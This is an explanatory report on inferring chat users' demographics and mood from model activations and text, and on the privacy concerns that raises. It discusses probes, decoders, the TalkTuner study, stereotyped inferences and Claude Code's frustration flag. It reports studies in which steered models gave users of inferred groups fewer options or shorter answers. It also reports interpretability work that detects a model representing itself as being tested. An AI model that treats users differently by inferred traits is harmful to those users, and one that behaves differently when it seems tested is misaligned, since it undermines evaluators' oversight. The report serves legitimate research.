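# Reading chat models' internal activations as data about their users: uses, privacy risks and law

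## What activations are and how they become data about a user

A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers typed messages in ordinary language. To produce an answer, it computes millions of intermediate numbers called activations. Some of these vary with the user's likely age, their mood, or whether they seem to want help with something dangerous. A small classifier can turn these activations into a score, which the company running the model can store, chart and act on, as it does with clicks and session lengths. Engineers use the word "telemetry" for usage data that a product automatically sends to its operator, and these scores could become part of it.

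The techniques come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates the first boom in classifiers on activations to between 2016 and 2019. At that time, researchers wanted to know whether a network's activations held facts about a sentence, such as its grammar or length. They only later asked about the person who wrote it. AI companies now run such classifiers on live conversations to catch dangerous requests, but many other uses of the idea exist only in research papers or sales material.

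### From a message to a list of numbers

A chat model does not work on letters. It splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Every layer has two parts. The attention part fetches information from earlier tokens, and the other part, a multi-layer perceptron, transforms whatever has arrived at the current token. Both add their result to the list and leave the earlier contents in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If h₀ is the starting list for a token, then, leaving out some rescaling,

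h at layer ℓ = h₀ + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added.

An activation, in the sense relevant to user data, is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

A single activation can hold information about a person because, by the last token of a message, attention has let the layers gather material from the whole conversation, such as the spelling, a mention of grandchildren or a curt tone. Training favours this, because a good prediction of the next words depends on who is writing. The result is a user model, an internal representation of the user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether user models affect what a system does. They compressed an activation into 128 numbers, shifted those numbers towards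 a different kind of user, and fed them back in. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this changed 78% of the answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, compared with 13% after a random shift of the same size. Film recommendations also changed.

### Probes

The simplest instrument for getting a score out of an activation is a linear probe:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the total x into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −3 gives 0.05.

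To find w, developers collect conversations with labels, for example 1 for "user is frustrated" and 0 for "not frustrated". They run each one through the chat model, which stays unchanged, and save the activation h at a chosen layer and token. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the score s with the label y for each conversation, and adds a small multiple of (y − s)h to w. This moves w towards the activation of a frustrated conversation that scored too low, and away from the activation of a calm one that scored too high. After many passes the weights settle, and the developers measure the errors on conversations that they held back from training.

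In *Undercurrent*, Alizishaan Khatri (2026) worked through a small example with a library for running probes on live models. Khatri took 2,000 online comments that raters had marked as toxic or not, and trained a probe on the activation at the last token in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The run took about four minutes on a laptop. The probe scored a friendly remark about a recipe at 0.025 and an insult at 0.991. These two examples make the probe look more accurate than it is, since it classified only about 78% of 300 held-out comments correctly. Khatri did not check the probe's calibration, so a score of 0.9 cannot be read as a 90% chance of toxicity.

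Probe results depend heavily on where the labels come from. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user, followed by an unrelated task. On similar prompts, these probes were almost perfect, with a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights all categories equally) of 0.98 or 0.99. On natural conversations, they scored about 0.4, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. Even the 0.7 score only measures agreement with the model's own multiple-choice guesses about the user, which Holmov and colleagues say can differ from the truth about the actual person.

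A probe can also rely on information that the chat model never uses. Barez and colleagues treat this as a serious limit because they want to explain how models work. It may not matter to a product team that only needs a score that tracks frustration. But the team should be concerned that the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied the label in the training data, such as short messages or swearing.

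### Sparse autoencoders and activation decoders

A probe is trained to detect a property chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can be trained without choosing one. This network learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary, with nearly all of the weights at zero for any given token. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of too many entries. The entries are called features, and people or another language model name them by looking at the texts on which each is most active. A label such as "annoyed customer" is therefore an interpretation of examples. Barez and colleagues consider a probe the more direct tool when the target is already chosen. An autoencoder suits an operator who wants to find out what varies across conversations before deciding what to measure.

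An activation decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after some placeholder tokens, add the activations into the decoder's own residual stream at those placeholders, and train the decoder on about a million examples with known answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this took ten hours on a single high-end chip. In the training recipe that *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adopts, 37.5% of the data is user modelling. A decoder can take questions for which nobody has built a probe, but its answers are less dependable than a probe's. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were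 too generic to check. Barez and colleagues also report that existing decoders commonly reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case reading the text would work just as well.

### Readouts about the user and readouts about the model

A readout is any score, label or description derived from activations. It can describe a person ("the user is upset") or the model's own behaviour ("the model is treating this as a test"), and much of the safety research concerns the second kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a decoder that writes free-form explanations of Claude's activations. Anthropic used it to look for signs that Claude represented its situation as an evaluation, and found them on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed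 to the use of their data for training.

The two kinds of readout are harder to separate in practice than in principle. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the decoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and its explanations repeatedly described the user's first language as Russian. The cause was faulty training data. The researchers were debugging a model, but they obtained a guess about a person's native language, based on spurious cues. The decoder also produces inferences about traits such as gender and occupation where the context allows. An operator who collects readouts only to monitor the model may therefore also collect inferences about its users.

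### One message, from activation to decision

Suppose that a customer types "I've asked three times and it still deletes my file." The server splits the message into tokens and runs them through the model. At the last token, software copies the activation from a middle layer and passes it to a frustration probe, which returns a score of 0.91. The software logs the score with the time, session, account number, model version and probe name. Another program then calculates the share of sessions that score above 0.8. A manager who sees that this share has risen from 4% to 6% since the last update might withdraw the update. An automated rule could also use the score and account number to send the customer a discount offer.

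Khatri's library, which anyone can download, covers the first half of this path. A configuration file names the layer, the token position and the probe. The probe can run inline, where it can stop the answer before the next token, or in the background, where it only observes. Background results go to a log file or to another web service. The library records the shape of each activation but not its contents. By default, it removes the prompt text before sending anything to a web service, but it still sends the probe's result. All of this requires access to the model while it runs. The model's owner has that access, as does anyone who hosts an open model, but a business that rents a chat model over the internet and receives only text does not. The library is at version 0.1, and its existence doesn't show that anyone has used it to read customers' moods.

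Each step loses information. The activation had thousands of numbers, the log has one, and the chart has a category called "frustrated" with a cut-off that somebody picked. A manager reading the chart will probably not know that the probe is wrong in, say, a fifth of cases, or that its labels came from a different kind of conversation.

### What it costs to score everyone

The following calculations are illustrative and do not describe any particular company. Suppose each of a chat model's activations contains 8,192 numbers. A linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations per token. The operator could instead send the text to a separate classifier, such as a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, the classifier needs about 16 billion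 operations per token, a million times as many. The probe needs far fewer because the chat model has already computed the activation.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because text classifiers can be much smaller than 8 billion parameters, and a search for swear words takes almost no computation. Counting operations also leaves out the time it takes to move data. When Khatri ran eight small neural-network probes at once on GPT-2, they added 1.28 milliseconds per generated token, about 2.7% of the time the token already took. That was on a laptop processor. The share would be larger on the graphics chips that serve real traffic, but there are no measurements for those yet. Activation decoders take far more computation than probes. Anthropic's writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so running it on every token would take hundreds of times as much computation as the chat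 itself, which the company calls impractical for large-scale monitoring.

Storage is another reason to keep scores rather than activations. At 8,192 numbers per token and 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one layer's activations for a 2,000-token conversation take about 33 megabytes. The text takes perhaps 8 kilobytes, and a single score takes four bytes. A million such conversations a day would produce 33 terabytes of activations or 4 megabytes of scores. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similar figure in practice, about 33 terabytes after compression for one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens. That is 11 kilobytes per token, compared with 16 in the example.

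An operator therefore has good reason to keep the scores and discard the activations. This protects users less than it might seem to, because an operator that keeps both the conversations and the model can produce the activations again. Goodfire produced its activations this way, by running finished texts through the model afterwards. The operator could then analyse last year's chats for things nobody had thought to look for at the time. It could also store a compact summary instead of the full activations. Holmov and colleagues summarised a user in 128 numbers, which would fit into 256 bytes, and probes on that summary recovered thirteen attributes almost as well as probes on the full activation.

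### The same score for different ends

An operator can use a distress score for safety, by showing the user a crisis line or having a reviewer look at the conversation. Such scores can also help improve the product, as when a team compares two versions of a model by how many users end up annoyed. The flag for user frustration in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, falls into this second category. A third use is commercial profiling, where the operator attaches the score to an account and uses it to time an offer, set a price or choose an advertisement. The score may be identical in all three cases, but the operator links it to different data. Comparing versions requires only totals, while showing a crisis message requires linking the score to the current session. Profiling requires an account identifier and scores kept over a long period, so a log that contains both can later be used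 for profiling even if a safety team set it up.

How much such a score matters depends partly on what it adds to the text the company already holds. It may add very little. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier given only the wording of conversations predicted users' attributes almost as well as published probes had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise concede that a language model given the full text would probably score high on the tests they used for their decoder. But a readout that adds nothing new can still change what a company does if it takes little enough computation to run on every message and is available before the answer begins.

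What happens to the score afterwards also matters, including who can see it, which account it is linked to, how long it is kept and what it triggers. Khatri's documentation advises operators to disclose what they monitor, to keep it no longer than necessary, and not to infer sensitive traits or watch people covertly. This is only advice to operators, and the software would run a probe for religion just as well as one for toxicity.

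## Reading who the user is: age, gender, education and wealth

Much of the research on reading a user's traits from activations goes back to a Harvard experiment described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, then let people watch the probes' output while chatting with the model. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on the test conversations. A later analysis attributes most of that accuracy to the wording of those conversations, and probes usually score much lower on conversations with real people.

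### Four traits in Llama-2

Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of conversations whose users had known traits, so they generated one with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. For each conversation, they assigned the user a trait ("This human user is a male") and told the model to make the conversation reflect it. The resulting 13,900 conversations averaged 7.5 turns. Age had four categories (under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64), education and socioeconomic status had three each, and gender had two. The researchers at first included non-binary users but removed them, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

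As a check, GPT-4 classified users' traits from the conversations. Its answers matched the assigned labels in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could not reliably identify a user's education unless the user had stated it.

Chen and colleagues trained a reading probe and a control probe for each category, using activations from different tokens. For the reading probe, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message and took the activation at the sentence's last token, where the model is about to name an age. For the control probe, they took the activation at the last token of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer the request. On held-out conversations, the reading probes scored between 94% and 98% and the control probes between 91% and 96%.

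The control probes are named after the next experiment, which altered the activations:

h′ = h + N·v

Here v is the direction that the probe's weights define and N is the strength of the shift, which the researchers set to 8. They applied the shift at ten layers until the answer was complete. For each trait they wrote 30 questions, for example how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each, such as one shifted towards an adolescent and one towards an older adult. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the traits. It matched every pair correctly for age and education, 97% for socioeconomic status and 93% for gender. Shifts along the reading probes' directions worked less well, at 80% to 93%, even though the reading probes were slightly more accurate. The best probe for reading a trait therefore need not be the best one for changing how the model treats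 the user.

Some of the altered answers would have made a real user spend more or given them fewer options. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unaltered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

In 2025 Chen, Wu and colleagues followed up with *What Kind of User Are You?*, a study of several open models. They trained probes only on synthetic conversations, then tested them on comments by real Reddit users who had reported their gender. The probes predicted it with 89.5% accuracy. Altering the models' user representations on 120 requests had the same effects as telling the models about the user directly. As the researchers gradually shifted the representation towards higher socioeconomic status, the prices of the items that a model suggested rose gradually too. Chen and colleagues describe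 the analysis as delicate, because the cues about a user are subtle and other differences between conversations can mimic them.

### A dashboard for the person being read

The Harvard group built its probes into TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows the current reading for each trait with a confidence percentage. A user can correct the panel by pinning a trait to 0% or 100%, which applies the shift described above and produces a new answer.

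Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the representation existed or was so accurate. But 78% is less impressive than it looks, because all the participants were adults with at least a college degree and 11 of the 19 were women. A rule that labelled everyone an adult woman with a college education would have been right about 86% of the time, or 82% if the two participants over 35 were over 64. The comparison is a little unfair because the rule relies on information about the sample that the probes didn't have, but the study gives no evidence that the probes could tell these participants apart.

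The readings were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), averaged over all turns, including the early ones. Some participants saw the answers change when they changed the readings. Three received longer or more detailed advice after setting their gender to male. Another, who had set socioeconomic status to low, asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives and got one that covered only eight days.

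Participants strongly wanted to see the panel (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to have the controls (6.0). Some of their reasons came from discomfort. Five disliked seeing a chatbot infer their demographics, and seven worried about privacy, including three who mentioned targeted advertising. One said they would rather see and adjust such a representation than have it stay hidden. The study had only 19 participants, mostly students and researchers, so it is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

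### What the wording alone gives away

A model computes its activations from the text, so a perfect reader of the text could always predict a trait at least as well as a perfect reader of the activations. Whether a particular probe score is impressive depends on how far a crude reading of the text would get. *How High Is 0.6?* calls this level the floor. For a numerical target T, such as a place's latitude, and a simple description O of the input, such as counts of letter combinations in the place's name, it is

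floor = 1 − (average variance of T that remains once O is known) / (total variance of T)

The ceiling is the same quantity for the full input, and the gap between the two is the headroom. A probe's result can then be expressed as the share of the headroom that it recovers:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as gender, the paper uses plain accuracy. It computed floors for the Harvard probes by training a classifier on the same synthetic conversations. The classifier used no language model, and its only inputs were the frequencies of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, with rarer ones weighted more heavily.

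| Trait | Most common category | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the uncertainty of the floor, and every control probe scores below the floor. With a ceiling of 1, the reading probe for gender recovers (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92), or about a quarter of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. For education, the share is negative. The gap is so small that a difference of one or two points changes these shares drastically, so the raw scores are the safer comparison here.

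The cues come from what the imaginary users write, since a classifier given only their turns was just as accurate (0.91 to 0.98). The classifier also partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations, including how GPT-3.5 writes female and male characters. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

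Other well-known probes pass the same test. One set of probes for whether a statement is true was trained on comparisons of numbers and then tested on translations from Spanish. The probes scored 0.97, while wording alone scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

The result means that the Harvard probes' high accuracy is no evidence that activations reveal more about a user than the text does. Llama-2 may still have a user model, but the conversations display each trait by design, so accuracy on them cannot show whether it does. The altered answers are separate evidence, and the floor does not affect them. The Reddit result suggests that the probes had learned something more general than patterns in GPT-3.5's prose, which should help little with comments by real people. But the poster does not compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of the comments.

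None of this reduces the privacy concern. If word counts are enough to predict a user's gender, any company that keeps its chat logs can predict it, even without access to activations.

### Right about the model, wrong about the person

In the TalkTuner study, the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man. The panel had labelled him female, although he had said nothing about his gender. The label was wrong, but it accurately described how the chatbot was treating him, a pattern Chen and colleagues saw repeatedly.

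A readout can therefore aim at two different targets, and Transluce, an AI research organisation, has tried to measure them separately. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a model's "revealed belief" about a user's trait by how the model answers when they continue the conversation with a question that depends on that trait. For example, if the user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the answer presupposes that the user lives in Japan. A second language model reads several such answers and estimates which value of the trait each one presupposes, and the average of these estimates is the revealed belief. This measures behaviour, so it doesn't require assuming that the model believes anything in the human sense.

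The researchers then trained activation decoders to predict a user's traits. The training data covers 80 traits and pairs a hidden instruction, such as a note that the user exercises a few times a month, with a question, such as how many calories to eat per day. They kept only the pairs for which the model's answer fitted the trait, which left 78,964 of about 399,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The decoder receives the activations from the user's question but not from the instruction, so it has to recover the trait from what the attention layers carried over from the instruction, then answer questions about it in words.

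For a harder test, the researchers used PRISM, a public collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a demographic survey. Revealed beliefs were hard to measure in these conversations. When asked to write a story about the user, for instance, Llama almost always made the main character female, whatever the conversation had been about. The only requests that worked were for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and for an obituary, and these worked only for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers kept the conversations in which both requests produced the same gender.

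On these, the decoder correctly predicted the participant's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers simply asked Llama. It predicted Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time. A linear probe trained on the participants' actual gender predicted the revealed belief less accurately than the decoder did. The difference comes from the training labels, since a probe trained on survey answers can rely on information that has no effect on the model's answers, while a decoder trained on the model's behaviour will reproduce the model's mistakes.

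Better decoders would not close the gap between a model's revealed belief about a user's gender and the user's actual gender. Suppose a model treats 70 of 100 users according to their actual gender and gets the other 30 wrong. A decoder that read the model's revealed belief without error would then be wrong about those 30 people. It would be ideal for a team that wants to know whether women get shorter answers because the model treats them as women. It would be a poor source for a customer database, where the column would be called "gender" and nobody would see that it recorded the model's belief.

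Transluce also tested whether the decoders track causes and not just correlations. The researchers identified neurons in Llama that push its answers towards those suited to a user from a particular country: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they strengthened these neurons, both the model's answers and the decoder's reading of the user's country shifted towards the matching country, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions.

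A decoder of this kind doesn't show what its answers are based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by adding a bottleneck. An encoder compresses the activation at each token to the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts, and the decoder sees only these concepts and the question, so an auditor can look up the concepts behind any answer. The system first learns to predict web text and then to answer questions about 78 traits. The training questions left out gender and age, but on these the system did about as well as a decoder given the full activation.

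The auditor may not learn much, however. In one published example, a hidden instruction implied that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which fit a male user but would be of little help to someone who wanted to contest the label.

### Real conversations and their topics

The hidden instructions in Transluce's training data state who the user is, which real users mostly don't do. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single real conversation reveals about the user. They used all 8,011 conversations in PRISM, which come from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and another 26,521 conversations from India and the United States.

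In one test, Kimi K2.6, a large open model, was given PRISM conversations and asked to pick one category for each of seven traits. The table compares its accuracy with that of always picking the most common category.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Most common category |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
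| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

Kimi beat the rule only on gender and English proficiency. It chose common categories such as "male" and "native speaker" too often. Transluce's decoder on the larger Llama-3.1-70B named the correct gender in 47% of PRISM conversations, well above the 26% and 6% from two ways of asking that model. Judging by the table, however, always naming the most common gender would do about as well.

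Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, with no person's conversations in both the training and the test data. In the later layers, the probes usually did better than random guessing and than always choosing the most common category. But their best macro-F1 scores were only around 0.4 with all categories and around 0.7 with two equally common ones. These single-conversation scores are far below the 94% to 98% in the synthetic tests, though newer models or several conversations from the same person might give better results. The Reddit comments, at 89.5%, remain an exception, perhaps because people write about their own lives more there than when testing a chatbot.

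To examine the consequences for users, the researchers also added a question at the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for, and compared the answers. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360 a year. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The conversation's topic predicted the answers better than the user's demographics did. Recommended salaries were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after conversations about looking for a job.

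But conversation topics differ between demographic groups. In PRISM, younger people discussed job searches more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, which went with more liberal answers to political questions. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore describe topics as proxies for demographic groups. When they added topics to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic variables fell by about 14%, so topics account for some of the group differences but not most of them. A company whose telemetry records only conversation topics can therefore still sort users partly by age or gender, without building a probe for either.

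### Stereotyped guesses

Real conversations often contain few clues about the user, but models respond predictably to a strong one. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes for gender, race and class on four open models. The training prompts stated these traits explicitly and also mentioned other people ("I'm poor, my neighbor is rich"), so that the probes would learn to separate the user from everyone else. The researchers then replaced the explicit statements with hints.

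A first name alone was enough for the gender probe in Magistral, a French model, to match the name's usual gender in the US census almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.989, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen woman's name as more female than a randomly chosen man's name 98.9% of the time. For surnames and race, the AUC was 0.984. When the user mentioned an occupation, the gender reading followed the share of women in that occupation, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. The class reading followed hourly wages less closely (0.40 to 0.70). These readings apply a population statistic to one person, so they will be right about most nurses but wrong about nearly all male nurses.

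Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested GPT-5, whose activations are not public. It declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when the context listed sports that people associate with men, it chose the stereotypically male job from a pair in about 83% of cases. The researchers conclude that the model infers gender implicitly and acts on it. A learned link between the sport and the job could produce the same choice without any representation of gender, and this can't be ruled out without access to the activations.

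Probes often read a user's identity better when the user states it, but not always. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that the synthetic users in the Harvard data reveal their traits mostly through stereotypes, so the effect of the stereotypes alone can't be measured. To separate stated identity from stereotypes, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user either states a trait in the first message or doesn't, then asks for advice over six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral or stereotypical for some group. The probes were trained only on the opening messages and included a "no information" category.

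When users had not stated their race, the probe on Gemma 2 9B labelled them Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and in 98.8% of those that mentioned stereotypically Asian items such as miso soup. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Asking the models directly would not have revealed this, because they named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?". Indirect requests sometimes revealed it. When a user with these interests asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

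Users who stated their identity in the first message were generally treated better, but some stereotyped readings came back. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when a user's later questions fitted stereotypes of another gender. For several groups in Gemma, including non-binary users and white users, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in 24% to 39%. The experiment did not cover users who notice a wrong assumption later and correct it.

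Neplenbroek and colleagues largely undid the effect by adding the probe's direction for the stated identity to the activations, much as TalkTuner does. The stated group was then the model's most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had stated no identity, trying to shift the models towards "no information" generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. An operator that can read a trait from activations therefore can't necessarily make the model ignore it.

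### Traits that nobody asked about

Probes and question-answering decoders report on traits that somebody chose in advance. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which the case of the English messages with Russian answers introduced, work without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of Claude together. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone:

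loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. A user's gender or occupation can appear in the text simply because it helps rebuild h. This makes the method useful for discovering what a model represents about people, but also hard to restrict to approved subjects.

When Anthropic looked for signs that Claude thought it was being tested, it used real conversations as a comparison. Some were random conversations from users who had opted in to training, and others had been flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. For each conversation, the researchers generated explanations at 50 random tokens of Claude's responses, and a grader searched them for such signs. The explanations could also contain facts about the users, although the grader did not look for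 these.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations also contain false claims about the context "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. In their analysis, which used ordinary documents rather than chats, claims about the general theme were right more often than names or supposed quotations. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean history included a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The researchers put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and true claims recurred more often than false ones.

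Keeping only repeated claims helps filter out those the decoder made up, but it doesn't correct for Claude's own errors. In the language-switching case, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". An analyst using this method would have recorded the user as a Russian speaker with some confidence.

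The wording of a question can also influence a decoder's answer. For example, asking whether the model represents the user as Russian suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording moved the scores of their own question-answering decoders by up to ten percentage points.

### When users see the readouts

TalkTuner's participants liked its panel, but the study did not measure whether it helped them predict the chatbot's behaviour. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this with a different display in a randomised experiment with 246 people. That display shows the model's empathy, toxicity, romantic tone, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sophistication and robotic style, but nothing about the user.

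To get a direction v for each trait, the researchers subtracted the average activation of answers that express the opposite from the average activation of answers that express the trait. The score is

s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the activation at the last token of the user's message. The display can therefore change before the model has written a word. On test prompts that asked for each trait at a level from 1 to 10, the scores followed the requested level closely, with an R² of at least 0.90.

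Participants read the instructions given to a chatbot, predicted how it would behave, talked to it for a set time and then rated its behaviour. Some saw no display, some saw a fixed one, and some saw one that changed after every turn. Both displays improved predictions and ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, and made participants less overconfident about predicting the chatbot. The changing display did better than the fixed one, also by about a third of a standard deviation, and participants found it about as easy to use.

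## Reading the user's mood: Claude Code's frustration flag and Claude's emotion vectors

In the best-documented case of an AI company logging its users' mood, Anthropic's Claude Code searched the text of every message for swear words and complaints, without using activations, and appears to have reported the matches to the company. Google and OpenAI have used language models to find subtler signs of emotion in text. Anthropic has also found directions in Claude's activations that correspond to emotions, but these mostly reflect the emotional content of the text and are a poor indicator of how the user feels.

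### The frustration flag in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, developers noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code. *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026) reports that the package people download to install the tool contained an extra file with the full code, about 512,000 lines. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no customer data.

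One of the leaked files scans each message for phrases that suggest frustration. It uses a regular expression, or regex, which is a compact description of the strings to look for. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026) reproduces the pattern. A shortened version looks like this:

`\b(wtf|awful|piece of (crap|junk)|so frustrating|this sucks)\b`

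The vertical bars separate alternatives, and each `\b` marks the edge of a word. Without these markers, "lawful" would match because it contains "awful", and "growth" because it contains "wth", another entry on the list. If the program finds even one match anywhere in the message, it logs "is_negative: true" to Anthropic's analytics, according to the developer Rahat Chowdhury, quoted in Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*.

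The pattern misses many complaints. "I've asked three times and it still deletes my file" contains none of the listed phrases. "This is useless" doesn't match either, because "useless" counts only after a particular swear word. The pattern also misses most complaints in other languages. And it flags some happy users. One Slashdot reader gave the example "wtf! It is working!", and "that's an awful lot faster, thanks" would also match.

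These errors matter less for the purpose Kim inferred from the code, which is to track whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. Kim told Scientific American (*WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*) that the flag doesn't change Claude's answers and is "just a product health metric". If annoyed programmers swear about as often after an update as before it, a jump in the flag rate suggests that frustration has risen, even though most annoyed programmers never trigger the flag. Kim attributed the choice of technique to the expense of running a language model over all of Claude Code's traffic.

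Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed the flag's purpose in a public reply to Chowdhury. He called the flag "one of the signals we use" to judge whether people are having a good experience, and said the team plots it on a dashboard as the "f***s" chart. He did not say in the reply how long the company keeps the flags or whether it can link them to accounts. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

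Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that a signal's simplicity is a poor guide to how it will eventually be used. A company can collect it for one purpose and later build it into other parts of the product in ways users neither expected nor agreed to. Bogen points to older internet platforms, where small behavioural cues came to determine what people saw and how the platforms categorised them. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this with the frustration flag. But Chowdhury also found a fuller mood classification that ran only for Anthropic's own employees. When an employee seemed frustrated, the tool prompted them to share the transcript, much like a request for a bug report. This use is benign, but it goes beyond counting because the tool responds to one person's apparent mood.

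The flag is based only on text. The leaked program runs on the user's computer and has no access to Claude's activations, which exist only on the servers that run Claude. A probe on those servers would add so little computation that the cost barrier Kim described would no longer apply. Anthropic would still have to show that the probe measured frustration.

### Asking a language model instead

Google has tried the more expensive method, using a language model to rate the sentiment of messages, on a small scale. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed about 36,000 messages that a sample of 372 regular users sent to Cider Chat, a coding assistant for programmers inside Google, over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. They left out the first message of every conversation because they treated each message as a reaction to the previous answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated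 the rest on a five-point scale from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive".

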